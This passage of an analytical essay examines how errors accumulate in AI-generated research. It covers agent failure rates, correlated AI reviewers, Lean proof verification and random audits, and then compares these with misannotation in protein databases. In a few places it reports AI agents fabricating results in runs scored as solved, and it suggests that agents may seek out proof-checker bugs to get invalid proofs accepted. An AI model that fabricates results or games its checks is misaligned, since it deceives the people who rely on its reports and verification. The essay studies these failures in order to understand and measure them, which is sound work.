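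Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that these curves can't establish whether the failure rate falls during a task. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, the average failure rate can fall even if each task's rate is constant, because the hard tasks account for most of the early failures.

Repeated runs of the same tasks can help show whether the hazard changes within a task. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a task is as likely as succeeding once at a task of the same kind that is twice as long. If double successes are more common than that, the hazard rises within tasks. Zhao applied this comparison to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five most capable models in the older of two data releases, he found evidence against a falling hazard, but this relies on assumptions that cannot be checked against the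 data. The same pattern would also appear if tasks became harder for AI faster than they became longer for people.

The failure rate may also stop falling once tasks are small enough. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. In that range, dividing work into smaller results would not reduce each one's error rate in proportion, so a longer chain of smaller results could be less reliable than a few large ones.

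Real research may also be harder than the test suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons for real work inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons estimated from a model's benchmark scores. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The trend in horizons is more robust than their absolute length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), varying the treatment of human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

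### Why a failed task is not an undetected error

A time horizon counts every failure, including runs in which the agent crashes or gives up. Nobody builds on those runs, so the error rate that matters for a chain is the share of *released* results that are wrong.

Suppose an agent does 80% of its tasks correctly, and its operators notice three-quarters of the failures and discard them. Out of 100 attempts, 85 results circulate and 5 of them are wrong, an error rate of about 6%. If the operators noticed none of the failures, the error rate would be 20%. So the same agent can have very different values of ε depending on how visible its failures are.

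The error rate can also be higher than the failure rate, because flawed work can pass a test. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 runs by AI agents on software, computer-use and bioinformatics tasks. In some runs that counted as solved, the agent had fabricated a result instead of computing it. METR also found that agents do substantially worse when evaluators judge their work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it.

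Judgment can be hard to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Such a design could circulate as a research result without failing an automatic test.

### Accuracy over long sequences

Sinha and colleagues measured how errors accumulate, using a task in which small models get a single step right almost every time. They gave each model a list of common words, each paired with a number. In every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most of the first models they tested made almost no errors on the opening turn. Yet even the best of them, which answered without writing out any reasoning, had gone wrong in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant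 error rate of 1% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

Accuracy fell partly because the models' earlier mistakes made later ones more likely. To show this, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of which were wrong. The more errors this history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models coped better than smaller ones with a long history, but no better with errors in it.

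Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They also handled far longer sequences. In a single turn, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432. If errors were equally likely at each step, GPT-5 would make roughly one error per 10,000 steps and Claude one per 1,900. These models date from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but adding numbers is much simpler than research.

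Making a model less susceptible to earlier mistakes doesn't correct those mistakes. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had a model keep a count over a long exchange. Once the count was corrupted, it stayed wrong because the model continued from whatever number was in its own history. Stating the correct count before each message fixed this, but stating it only once did not reliably keep the count correct. The correct values came from outside the model, so they worked much like an independent check.

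In more realistic work, errors cluster strongly. Rahman and colleagues had people label the steps of agent runs and found that a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong when the previous step was wrong. After a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%. Hard tasks could produce some of this clustering without one error causing another. But *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites repeated runs of the same models on the same tasks, in which a tool call that departed from the usual path raised the chance of another departure by 22.7 percentage points.

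The clustering makes the damage harder to repair, because someone who fixes the first mistake then has to look for the ones that followed. It doesn't change the break-even rule, which depends only on how likely the first error is.

Other evidence suggests that multiplying the success rates of individual steps can underestimate how often a whole chain succeeds. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on simulated business workflows in which agents send requests to software services. The models passed 93% of individual subtasks and 74% of 20-subtask chains, excluding chains that no model passed. With those chains included, the figure was 61%. Success on the 20-subtask chains was 33 percentage points higher than the product of the success rates for their subtasks.

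Part of the gap probably arises because the subtasks depended on one another only in places, so agents could skip work that the final answer didn't require. A typical successful run used 14 requests for 20 nominal subtasks. Research may be similar, since citations and imports also include more than a result needs.

### Errors that survive checking

If authors use AI to check their work before releasing it, the remaining errors are the ones the AI could not find. Suppose 10% of a field's results are wrong, and an AI checker can catch four-fifths of them. Once every author uses it, the error rate falls to 2%. But running the same checker again would find nothing new, so its approval no longer makes a released result more likely to be correct.

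Using the same AI to produce and check results affects chain depth as well as the error rate. Under random attachment, a load of 100 and an error rate of 2% gave a reliability of 89%, assuming checks had removed every error from the oldest results. If those checks used the same AI and missed the same errors, the chain is effectively unverified back to its first result, and reliability in a field of 100,000 results would be about 77%. Crediting the same checker with both a lower error rate and a shallower chain therefore counts its benefit twice.

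Gehrunger's later figure has a similar weakness. If authors had already removed the errors that an AI model could find, another search by a similar model would find few. Removing those errors is an improvement, but the second search doesn't measure how many errors of other kinds remain. Castillo-Ramirez makes the same point about his own checks of a few dozen papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five papers, and all of those mistakes were real, but he doesn't know how many it missed in the others.

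### Errors that agents share

Agents that run on the same model tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the model either always succeeded or always failed at the task. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of the sets. The difference could reflect how much tasks vary in difficulty as much as any shared mistake, but in either case a second attempt adds less information than it seems to.

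A single chain can be more likely to be sound when its steps share a source of error than when they fail independently. If one misconception has a 2% chance of being present and spoils all 30 steps when it is, the chain is sound 98% of the time. If each step instead had an independent 2% chance of error, the chain would be sound only 55% of the time. But when the shared misconception is present, it also spoils every other chain that relies on the same idea.

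Separate arguments for one conclusion also provide less protection when they share errors, because a shared mistake invalidates them all. A field that relies on one model could therefore have a low average error rate and still risk occasional failures that affect much of its work at once.

### Conclusions that survive a false premise

The break-even rule treats a result as lost if anything it depends on is wrong. Castillo-Ramirez's theorem shows that this is too strict, and even a little tolerance for errors makes a large difference in a long chain.

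Let h be the chance that a wrong premise makes the next result wrong too, even if the next step is otherwise sound. The share of wrong results then stops rising with depth and levels off at

ε / (1 − (1 − ε)h).

If h is 90%, one link in ten stops an error from passing to the next result. With an error rate of 2%, the share of wrong results then never exceeds 17%, and the last result of a 30-step chain is right 83% of the time. The last result of the three-step chain with a 10% error rate is right only 75% of the time, so the deeper chain is now more reliable. If h is 95%, the two chains are about equally reliable, and the last result of each is right 74% of the time.

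Whether research reaches that level is unclear. The 30.5% of agent runs that succeeded despite a first mistake give a very rough comparison. If about twenty steps usually remained after the mistake, that success rate would mean fewer than one step in fifty absorbed it. At one in fifty, the last result of the 30-step chain is right about 65% of the time, still less often than the last result of the three-step chain. But steps in an agent's run aren't research results, and the rate surely varies by field.

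### Errors that later work exposes

Building on a result also tests it, since a false premise can lead to a program that crashes or a prediction that fails. If each use has a 5% chance of exposing an error, 30 independent uses expose it 79% of the time. If a result initially had a 10% chance of being wrong, surviving 30 such uses lowers that chance to about 2%. Heavily used results can therefore be more reliable than their lack of formal checks suggests.

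Fast cycles help because errors are noticed sooner. If each use of a wrong result has a 5% chance of exposing the error, the result supports about twenty later ones on average before someone notices. That takes twenty months with a monthly cycle but less than a day if an agent extends its work every hour. The number of wasted results is the same, but the hourly agent loses far less time, provided each use really tests the earlier result.

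That condition holds better in some fields than in others. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents often failed to notice their mistakes but recovered anyway, because the programs they ran gave detailed feedback. Agents operating a computer noticed more of their mistakes but got less useful feedback and stayed stuck. Analysis with no external test is the worst case. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that reuse an early mistake, such as a missing filter in a data query, and produce output that is internally consistent but wrong. Because the output is consistent, even thirty such uses would not expose the mistake.

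Someone also has to trace a failure back to its source. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading AI models to find the first mistake in failed runs. The best model found it in 27% of software runs and 32% of computer-use runs, and accuracy fell as runs grew longer.

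## How far proof checkers and AI reviewers raise the verification rate

A field that struggles to trace failures to their source can instead try to catch errors before anyone builds on them, and machines can do some of that checking. Suppose machines verify a share a of everything the field produces, while people still check μ results a month. People then face only

(1 − a)λ

results a month. If a is 90%, a tenfold rise in output leaves people with as many results to check as before, and a hundredfold rise leaves them with ten times as many. The table applies this to the earlier example field, where people can check 80 results a month.

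| Results a month | Share machines verify | Left for people | Monthly growth of unverified stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 100 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 100 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 90% | 1,000 | 920 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 100 | 20 |

If output rises k-fold, machines have to verify 1 − 1/k of it to leave no more for people to check than before. That share is 90% for a tenfold rise, 99% for a hundredfold rise and 99.9% for a thousandfold rise. To stop the number of unverified results from growing, machines have to verify slightly more, 92% at 1,000 results a month and 99.2% at 10,000.

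This assumes that a result needs no human attention once a machine has verified it. If each machine-verified result still takes a fraction h of a full human check, the total human work is equivalent to (1 − a + ah)λ full checks. With h at 10% and a at 90%, 1,000 results a month require the equivalent of 190 full checks instead of 100. Even if machines verified everything, the capacity for 80 full human checks a month would cover only 800 results.

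### What a proof checker establishes

Machines check most thoroughly when the result is a formal proof. *Lower Bound of 22 for 3x3 Matrix Multiplication over the Integers* (2026) explains how this works in Lean. A theorem compiles only if Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, accepts every step. An auditor reads the definitions and statements but doesn't need to open the proofs, which are in a separate folder. The auditor then compiles the code and confirms that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Finally, the auditor repeats the check with an independent kernel, in case something in the proof files has interfered with the first one.

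Until recently, people had to write formal proofs by hand, which kept *a* close to zero. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that his formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic's AI formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of code.

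The same month, about ten thousand OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours and proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth external force drives the fluid. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, formalizing and checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours. That was about a fifth of the time it took to produce the proof, so machine checking could easily keep pace in this case.

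OpenAI's October release was less complete. About 45% of its 722 manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. If all that code verified the papers' main results, a would be 45%, enough to absorb only a 1.8-fold rise in output. But for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one manuscript proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. If the main theorem is missing equally often across all the manuscripts with code, about 39% of the 722 have a formal version of their main theorem, enough to absorb a 1.6-fold rise.

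### Whether the formal statement means what the paper claims

The kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't check that the statement matches what the author meant. The Xena post gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, stating that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

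If a mistake in the Lean statement makes a theorem false, no proof of it will compile, so someone would soon notice. A mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because Lean may accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured how much people have to read to rule this out. They examined ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026, two months before the larger release. The proofs totaled 20.6 MB and the statements 55.6 KB, a ratio of 379 to 1. If reading time were proportional to size, h would be about 0.26%, and the time needed for 80 full checks a month would cover about 30,000 results.

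Checking the formal statements takes more work than their length suggests, however. They introduced 218 new definitions instead of using ones that Mathlib's contributors had already reviewed. Someone who knows both the subject and Lean has to compare each definition with its standard meaning. One of the ten results, a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, was still in dispute four weeks after its release, although its formal statement is only 223 lines long.

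The amount of reading varies widely between projects. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) reports that people need to audit only 170 lines to know what its theorems say, because Mathlib supplies almost everything else. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-generated library. The Xena post reports that its author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully, and considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right. Proving a demanding theorem does test its definitions to some extent, since a wrong definition would often make the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove.

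Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine can take over this work, even in principle. Before a machine could compare a formal statement with an informal question, someone would have to formalize the question and then know whether that version was faithful. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) reach a similar conclusion from the theory of computation in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*. They show that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve.

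These arguments rule out a procedure that always works, but they don't show that an AI model would judge a particular statement worse than a person, who has no such procedure either. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) gives some evidence that AI can help. People formalized and reviewed one statement from each of 50 papers, and AI models then audited the results. The models found mistakes in 11 of the formal statements. In 7 other cases, they found that the paper had omitted an assumption without which its theorem was false. So AI audits can reduce h, though people still reviewed each finding.

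AI-written formalizations also contain mistakes that Lean doesn't catch. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that formalizes whole research papers. Four experts compared its output with 20 papers and judged 473 of 494 items (95.7%) faithful. The other 21 had all compiled without gaps.

If each author relied on what the previous *paper* claimed, a 4.3% rate of misstatement would leave a chain of thirty results entirely faithful only about 27% of the time. But if each new proof uses the previous *Lean theorem*, the kernel checks it against what that theorem actually states. If an earlier statement contains an unintended assumption, the later proof must satisfy it or it won't compile. Misstatements then don't accumulate, and people need to audit only the final statement and the definitions it uses. Formal mathematics loses this large advantage over a literature of papers when authors go back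 to citing the prose.

The dispute over Navier–Stokes shows why the written proof still matters. Bastounis and colleagues argue that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written one. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) points out that they do not claim the written proof is wrong. If the formal statement is faithful to the theorem, the theorem is true whichever route the Lean proof takes. But if the two proofs do not correspond, the Lean check offers no assurance about the written argument, and anyone who borrowed a step from that argument would be using an unverified result.

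In late September, Gusev and Bernal Neira reported that independent mathematicians had not finished reviewing the 166-page written report. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the problem, said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that it would deliberately take its time evaluating the solution. In October, Hales listed the result among formalized theorems.

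### When the checker itself is wrong

Proof checkers, like other software, have bugs. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, describe a series of failures in the summer of 2026 in which Lean's kernel accepted invalid AI-generated proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture. An independent checker made the same mistake because its design had the same blind spots. They warn that one false statement in a core library would let people formally prove anything, and could invalidate everything built on that library.

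People writing ordinary proofs would seldom run into such a bug by accident. AI agents are more likely to seek it out and find it, because training can reward them for getting a proof accepted by any means.

Gusev and Bernal Neira's study shows how much a faulty checker can distort the machine share. Its agents withdrew a claim of certified bounds for 269 of 289 problems, and only 188 passed a recheck. The checking program had not enforced some mathematical conditions the bounds required, and some supposedly exact calculations were off by up to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. After the repair, a new run using the same procedure for every problem certified bounds for 203.

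In the model, the machine share a fell from 93% to 65% and then recovered to 70%. The number of problems without a certificate rose from 20 to 101 and then fell to 86. When the machine share is high, a moderate overestimate of it can leave people with several times as much work as expected.

The episode also shows the advantage of machine checks. The agents had kept every record, so after repairing the program they could rerun it to find every affected certificate. Human reviewers who discovered that they had misunderstood a condition for years would have to reread everything they had approved.

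### Building on proofs that nobody has read

DeMillo and Lipton would object even to a perfect checker. In 1979, they and the computer scientist Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process, in which people read its proof, criticize it, simplify it and use it elsewhere. A proof that only a machine can follow skips this process. People can learn from it that a theorem is true, but a student gets no technique to use on another problem. DeMillo and Lipton conclude that an unreadable proof does not function as a proof. De Toffoli and Duede take a similar view in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, a response to the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. They hold that a proof has to give people insight and understanding.

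One argument for proof checkers is that people can safely build on a checked proof without reading it. Hales points out that someone who needs a standard inequality can cite it from Mathlib instead of proving it again. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that mathematicians like Lean mainly because it lets them work with people they have never met.

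The reply is more convincing for unverified chains. Whether a chain holds depends on whether its results are true, and a later proof can use a true theorem that nobody understands. DeMillo and Lipton also predict that formal provers will never verify truly interesting theorems, which the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contradicts.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, raises a more modest objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes claims that Lean has verified, but calls this basically an appeal to authority. That is fair, but citing a journal article without checking it is also an appeal to authority, and Lean's reliability is easier to test than a referee's.

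Still, a lack of understanding can weaken verification. Kallel and El Louadi point out that people who read a proof line by line used to notice whether the statement made sense. Automatic checking removes that reading, so someone now has to audit the statement deliberately. DeMillo and Lipton suggest that AI developers pick one theorem at a time and defend it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society. This would provide the audit and some of the understanding, but only as fast as people can discuss each theorem.

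In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), who are experienced Lean users, support formalizing mathematics on a large scale but expect a rushed effort to do lasting damage. Their caution makes sense because a badly chosen definition in a shared library affects everything that later uses it.

### AI review of other research

Most research has no formal proof, so machines have to rerun or judge it. People rarely rerun published computations, because doing so can take days or weeks. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that agents have already tried to reproduce calculations from more than a hundred published papers, and that automated tools can inspect suitable code and data cheaply. But a rerun is only a local check, and if a bug in the code made a number wrong, the rerun will reproduce it.

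Agents also need released materials to rerun a study. Of the 24 AI research systems that *Autonomous Research Agents* covers, 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. If a whole field released materials at these rates, reruns could not raise *a* above 38%.

Good records also help AI reviewers judge claims. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a test in which AI auditors checked 50 claims from each of three research systems against that system's records. The auditors were more accurate with DiscoveryAgent's records, which store how each result came about, than with those of the other two systems. DiscoveryAgent's developers ran this test themselves, but it is plausible that auditors can find more errors when they can see where a number came from.

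No single figure describes how many errors AI reviewers catch. In the tests by Rahman and colleagues, the best model located the first mistake in about 30% of failed agent runs, but the AI audits of formal statements found mistakes that the human authors and reviewers had missed. In Gusev and Bernal Neira's runs, agents found every error known so far, including some major ones, before any person had looked. But nobody independently reviewed the same material, so the share of errors the agents caught can't be calculated.

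Human reviewers find only a quarter to a third of planted errors and weaknesses. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that reviewers also agree with one another only weakly and improve little with training. Referees worked for years on Hales's original proof of the Kepler conjecture and could not certify it, so he turned to a computer. The human detection rate can't be compared directly with the AI figure of about 30%, because the human reviewers were looking for planted flaws in a manuscript, while the AI was looking for the first wrong step in a long run.

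An AI reviewer can also produce reviews without verifying anything. You et al. warn against training AI to predict human reviewers' scores, because this produces more scores without more checks. They cite an experiment at NeurIPS 2024 in which an AI assistant checked authors' answers to a checklist. Compliance improved, but authors could satisfy the assistant by making up justifications. Reviews of this kind shouldn't count toward *a*.

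### Many reviewers, few independent votes

If one AI reviewer misses too much, a field could use several, but this helps only as far as they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

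The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best single member was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong about 9% of the time.

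Some of this may be specific to the task. An answer counted as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, and people disagreed with each other to a moderate or high degree on two-thirds of the items. Models might share a reasonable reading that most people reject. But people did better by the same measure, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three sets of questions Kohli used.

*SynthAVE* (2026) found a similar limit in labeling products for online shops, estimating that 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation between judges was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Using another developer's model therefore helps more than changing the prompt, though neither comes close to adding a full independent vote. Unlike Kohli's panel, this one was more accurate than any of its members.

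Correlation does even more harm when reviewers search for errors. Suppose each of nine reviewers catches a third of all errors. If they work independently, all nine miss about 2.6% of the errors. If their misses are as correlated as those of Kohli's judges, a standard model of correlated outcomes (the beta-binomial) predicts that all nine miss about 28%. Catching six-sevenths of the errors, as the earlier theorem requires, would take five independent reviewers but about 35 correlated ones. These figures hold only if the correlation Kohli measured also applies to reviewing research, which nobody seems to have tested.

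### Measuring reviewer error by random audits

Before researchers count approval by AI reviewers as verification, they need to know how often those reviewers approve wrong results. Gusev and Bernal Neira propose that experts check a random sample of the results that agents accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat the audit whenever the models change. Manufacturers use the same method when they produce too many items to inspect each one.

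If the true error rate is e, a random sample of n results contains no errors with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. When experts find no errors in a sample, they can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about

3/n.

Finding no errors in a sample of 300 accepted results puts the error rate below 1%, whether the agents have accepted a few thousand results or a million. The human work needed to measure reviewers' reliability therefore doesn't grow with output, unlike the work of auditing every formal statement.

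Frequent new models make even this hard to sustain. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra eight weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol. In eight weeks, people in the example field could audit about 150 results if they did nothing else, and finding no errors in those would show only that the error rate is below about 2%. Experts also miss errors, which weakens the conclusion further. If they notice only a third of the errors in the results they audit, finding none in 300 results shows only that the rate is below about 3%.

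Even a low bound on the error rate may also be too high for long chains. With an error rate of 1%, a single accepted result is quite safe to use, but thirty in a row are all correct only 74% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take a sample of about 3,000 results with no errors, and people who can check 80 results a month would need more than three years to check that many.

Random audits work well against a flaw that affects many results. If experts had examined ten randomly chosen certificates of the swarm study's 269, they would have had a 97% chance of including at least one of the 81 that later failed. Audits are much less likely to find a single false lemma, even one that thousands of later results use. In a field of 10,000 results, a random sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including that lemma.

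## Protein databases, where automated annotation outran experiment

Biologists have dealt with chains of unverified results since the 1990s. Genome sequencing gives them new proteins far faster than anyone can test what those proteins do. Software therefore describes most of them by copying the descriptions of similar proteins, and later software copies those descriptions to other proteins.

### How one annotation becomes many

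A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists can read its sequence from the gene that encodes it. Finding out what the protein does takes an experiment, such as making it and measuring which chemical reaction it speeds up. Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009) wrote in *Annotation Error in Public Databases* that laboratory techniques could handle a few thousand proteins at a time, while databases already held millions.

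Software therefore infers a protein's function from its ancestry, since proteins with a common ancestor tend to have similar sequences and often have similar functions. A program compares a new sequence with those in a database, finds a close match that already has a description, and copies that description, or *annotation*, to the new entry. The copied annotation can be wrong because the two proteins have different functions despite their similarity (a per-step error) or because the match's annotation was already wrong (an inherited error). Later searches can match the new entry and copy its annotation again, so an annotation can end up many copies away from the nearest experiment.

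The copying is usually invisible, but a typing mistake once exposed it. Promponas, Iliopoulos and Ouzounis (2015), in *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction*, found 99 entries that described a protein as "Putaitve". People are unlikely to have made that mistake 99 times independently, so software must have copied it.

They also traced a more serious error. In May 2010, an entry appeared for a fungal protein that supposedly joined part of the cell's nuclear pore to aconitase, a metabolic enzyme. The aconitase half was probably an artifact of how software had assembled the genome. Between November 2012 and April 2014, four proteins from other fungi entered the databases labeled as aconitases, although they resemble only the nuclear-pore half.

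### How little of it anyone has checked

UniProt, a central public collection of protein sequences and annotations, has two sections. Expert curators review the entries in Swiss-Prot, while software annotates those in TrEMBL. The January 2026 release had 574,627 reviewed entries and 202,556,314 unreviewed ones, or about 350 unreviewed for each reviewed (UniProt, 2026).

The reviewed section had grown to 576,073 entries by November, according to Expasy's *UniProtKB/Swiss-Prot protein knowledgebase release 2026_04 statistics* (2026). At that pace, curators would need more than 100,000 years to review the unreviewed entries. This slightly understates how much work curators do, because they also update old entries, but no realistic amount of hiring would close the gap.

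An entry can be reviewed without anyone having done an experiment. Only 21.2% of the reviewed entries have direct evidence that the protein exists, and for 66.9% curators infer its existence from related proteins. Evidence that a protein exists also doesn't show what it does. Even if someone had tested the function of all 122,069 proteins in the 21.2%, they would make up only about 0.06% of all UniProt entries. Some unreviewed entries have experimental support too, but it would take almost two million of them to bring the share to 1%.

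UniProt's unreviewed total fell because entries were removed, not because they were verified, so the fall does not show that checking has caught up. UniProt (2025) announced that from the first release of 2026 it would keep unreviewed entries mainly for reference proteomes, the complete sets of proteins it selects to represent species. *Biocuration Insights* lists the initial drop in TrEMBL's size among the drawbacks of UniProt's recent changes.

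### How errors build up as copying continues

Gilks, Audit and colleagues (2005), in *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases*, describe how copying produces "chains of misannotation". Their 2002 probabilistic model of a simple database predicted that accuracy falls as the database grows. The 2005 paper applies the same theory to databases arranged in levels, to see how quality differs between levels.

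A much simpler model is enough to show why accuracy falls. Suppose a database starts with n₀ entries that experiments have confirmed. Each later entry copies its annotation from a random existing entry, and each copy has a chance ε of going wrong. This works like the earlier model in which each result builds on one random premise, with the growth of the database in place of the load. When the database has grown to n entries, the share with correct annotations is about

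(n/n₀)^(−ε).

Now suppose that experiments supply the annotations for a share q of the new entries and software copies the rest. The share of wrong entries then levels off at

ε(1 − q) / (q + ε(1 − q)).

The table shows the share of wrong entries when 5% of copies go wrong.

| Growth of the database | No new experiments | 1% of new entries tested | 10% of new entries tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| tenfold | 11% | 11% | 9% |
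| thousandfold | 29% | 28% | 20% |
| millionfold | 50% | 47% | 27% |
| eventual level | 100% | 83% | 31% |

Testing 1% of new entries makes almost no difference for a very long time, because each experiment helps only the entry it tests and later entries that copy from it. Experiments probably cover much less than 1% of UniProt's entries.

*Clustering the annotation space of proteins* (Kunin and Ouzounis, 2005) cites a suggestion that errors may spread exponentially as databases grow. In this model, if the database grows exponentially, the numbers of errors and correct entries both do too, and the error rate rises slowly. With no new experiments, each tenfold increase in database size lowers the share of correct entries by about a tenth.

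If software may instead copy only from tested entries, the share of wrong entries never exceeds 5%, however large the database becomes, because no chain is longer than one copy. A database with reviewed and unreviewed entries gets similar protection if software copies annotations only from the reviewed ones. If 2% of the reviewed entries are wrong and 5% of copies fail, about 7% of the unreviewed entries are wrong. The protection weakens if curators copy unreviewed annotations into reviewed entries.

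The drawback is that many proteins have no close relative that anyone has tested, and inferences from distant relatives fail more often. Even so, copying directly from a distant tested protein is the better choice if it fails less than about 33% of the time. That is the error rate for new entries after thousandfold growth under unrestricted copying, when an annotation has been copied about seven times on average before it reaches a new entry.

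### Measuring the errors

Earlier estimates of the error rate compared different groups' annotations of the same small genomes and suggested that at least 8% were wrong. This method gives only a lower limit, since two groups may have copied the same mistake. Schnoes and colleagues instead compared annotations with experimental knowledge.

They chose 37 families of enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions. All members of a family carry out the same reaction in the same way, and experiments had established how each of these families works. The families belong to six superfamilies, whose members share an ancestor and some of their chemistry but carry out different reactions. In February 2006, Schnoes and colleagues downloaded four databases and collected 7,255 sequences whose annotations placed them in one of the 37 families. An annotation counted as correct if the sequence

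1. resembled the superfamily,
2. resembled the particular family,
3. contained the amino acids that the reaction needs, and
4. matched the family at least as well as its most distant confirmed member.

Swiss-Prot did best, with almost no errors in four of the six superfamilies, although a few of its families had high error rates. Error rates were much higher in GenBank NR and TrEMBL, where software produced most of the annotations, and in KEGG, a database of metabolic pathways. The table gives average error rates for three of the superfamilies.

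| Superfamily | GenBank NR | TrEMBL | KEGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| enolase | 24% | 22% | 22% |
| crotonase | 12% | 32% | 46% |
| terpene cyclase | 5% | 8% | 3% |

In the worst superfamily, the haloacid dehalogenases, the average error rate was above 60%. For 10 of the 37 families, more than 80% of the annotations in at least one database were wrong. The classification seems reliable, because when other researchers later tested 27 of the proteins in the laboratory, the results agreed with it for 26.

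Schnoes and colleagues found that almost none of the sequences submitted to GenBank NR in 1993 had a wrong annotation, but about 40% of those submitted in 2005 did. They had expected accuracy to improve over time, because annotation methods had improved and there was more data to compare with.

Copying could produce a rise of this size. In the simple model, 40% of new entries are wrong after thousandfold growth if about 6.4% of copies fail. But in 1993 many sequences probably came from laboratories studying that particular protein, whereas by 2005 large genome projects were submitting sequences that nobody had studied individually. First-hand errors may therefore have increased along with inherited ones.

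Schnoes and colleagues found more direct, though inconclusive, evidence of copying. When they mapped the sequences by similarity and by year, proteins with early errors gained similar neighbors with the same wrong annotation. One protein labeled "mandelate racemase" is probably a different enzyme, and eleven very similar sequences have the same label. But a single program that misjudged all twelve independently would produce the same pattern. GenBank NR doesn't record how each annotation arose, so nobody can tell from the database how much of the error was copied.

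The errors are also milder than the percentages suggest. In 85% of cases, the annotation was more specific than the evidence allowed, typically naming one reaction when the sequence showed only that the protein belonged to the superfamily. *More Than 1,001 Problems with Protein Domain Databases* points out that most of these annotations were still right about the protein's shape and overall function. They can give a rough idea of what a protein does, but a researcher who needs a particular reaction could waste months on the wrong protein. The 37 families were probably also harder to annotate than average, because related enzymes with different reactions are easy to confuse.

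Nobody seems to have repeated the whole comparison with current data. The closest update, *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* (2021), covers one class of enzymes, EC 1.1.3.15, in more depth. The researchers tested 122 proteins from the class in the laboratory. Many did not carry out the expected reaction, and the tests identified four other reactions among them. From these results and sequence similarities, the researchers inferred that at least 78% of the class may be misannotated. This shows that very high error rates were not confined to the databases of 2006, but results from one class can't show whether the overall rate has risen or fallen. *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence* still describes the extent of database errors as poorly understood.

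### What curators did about it

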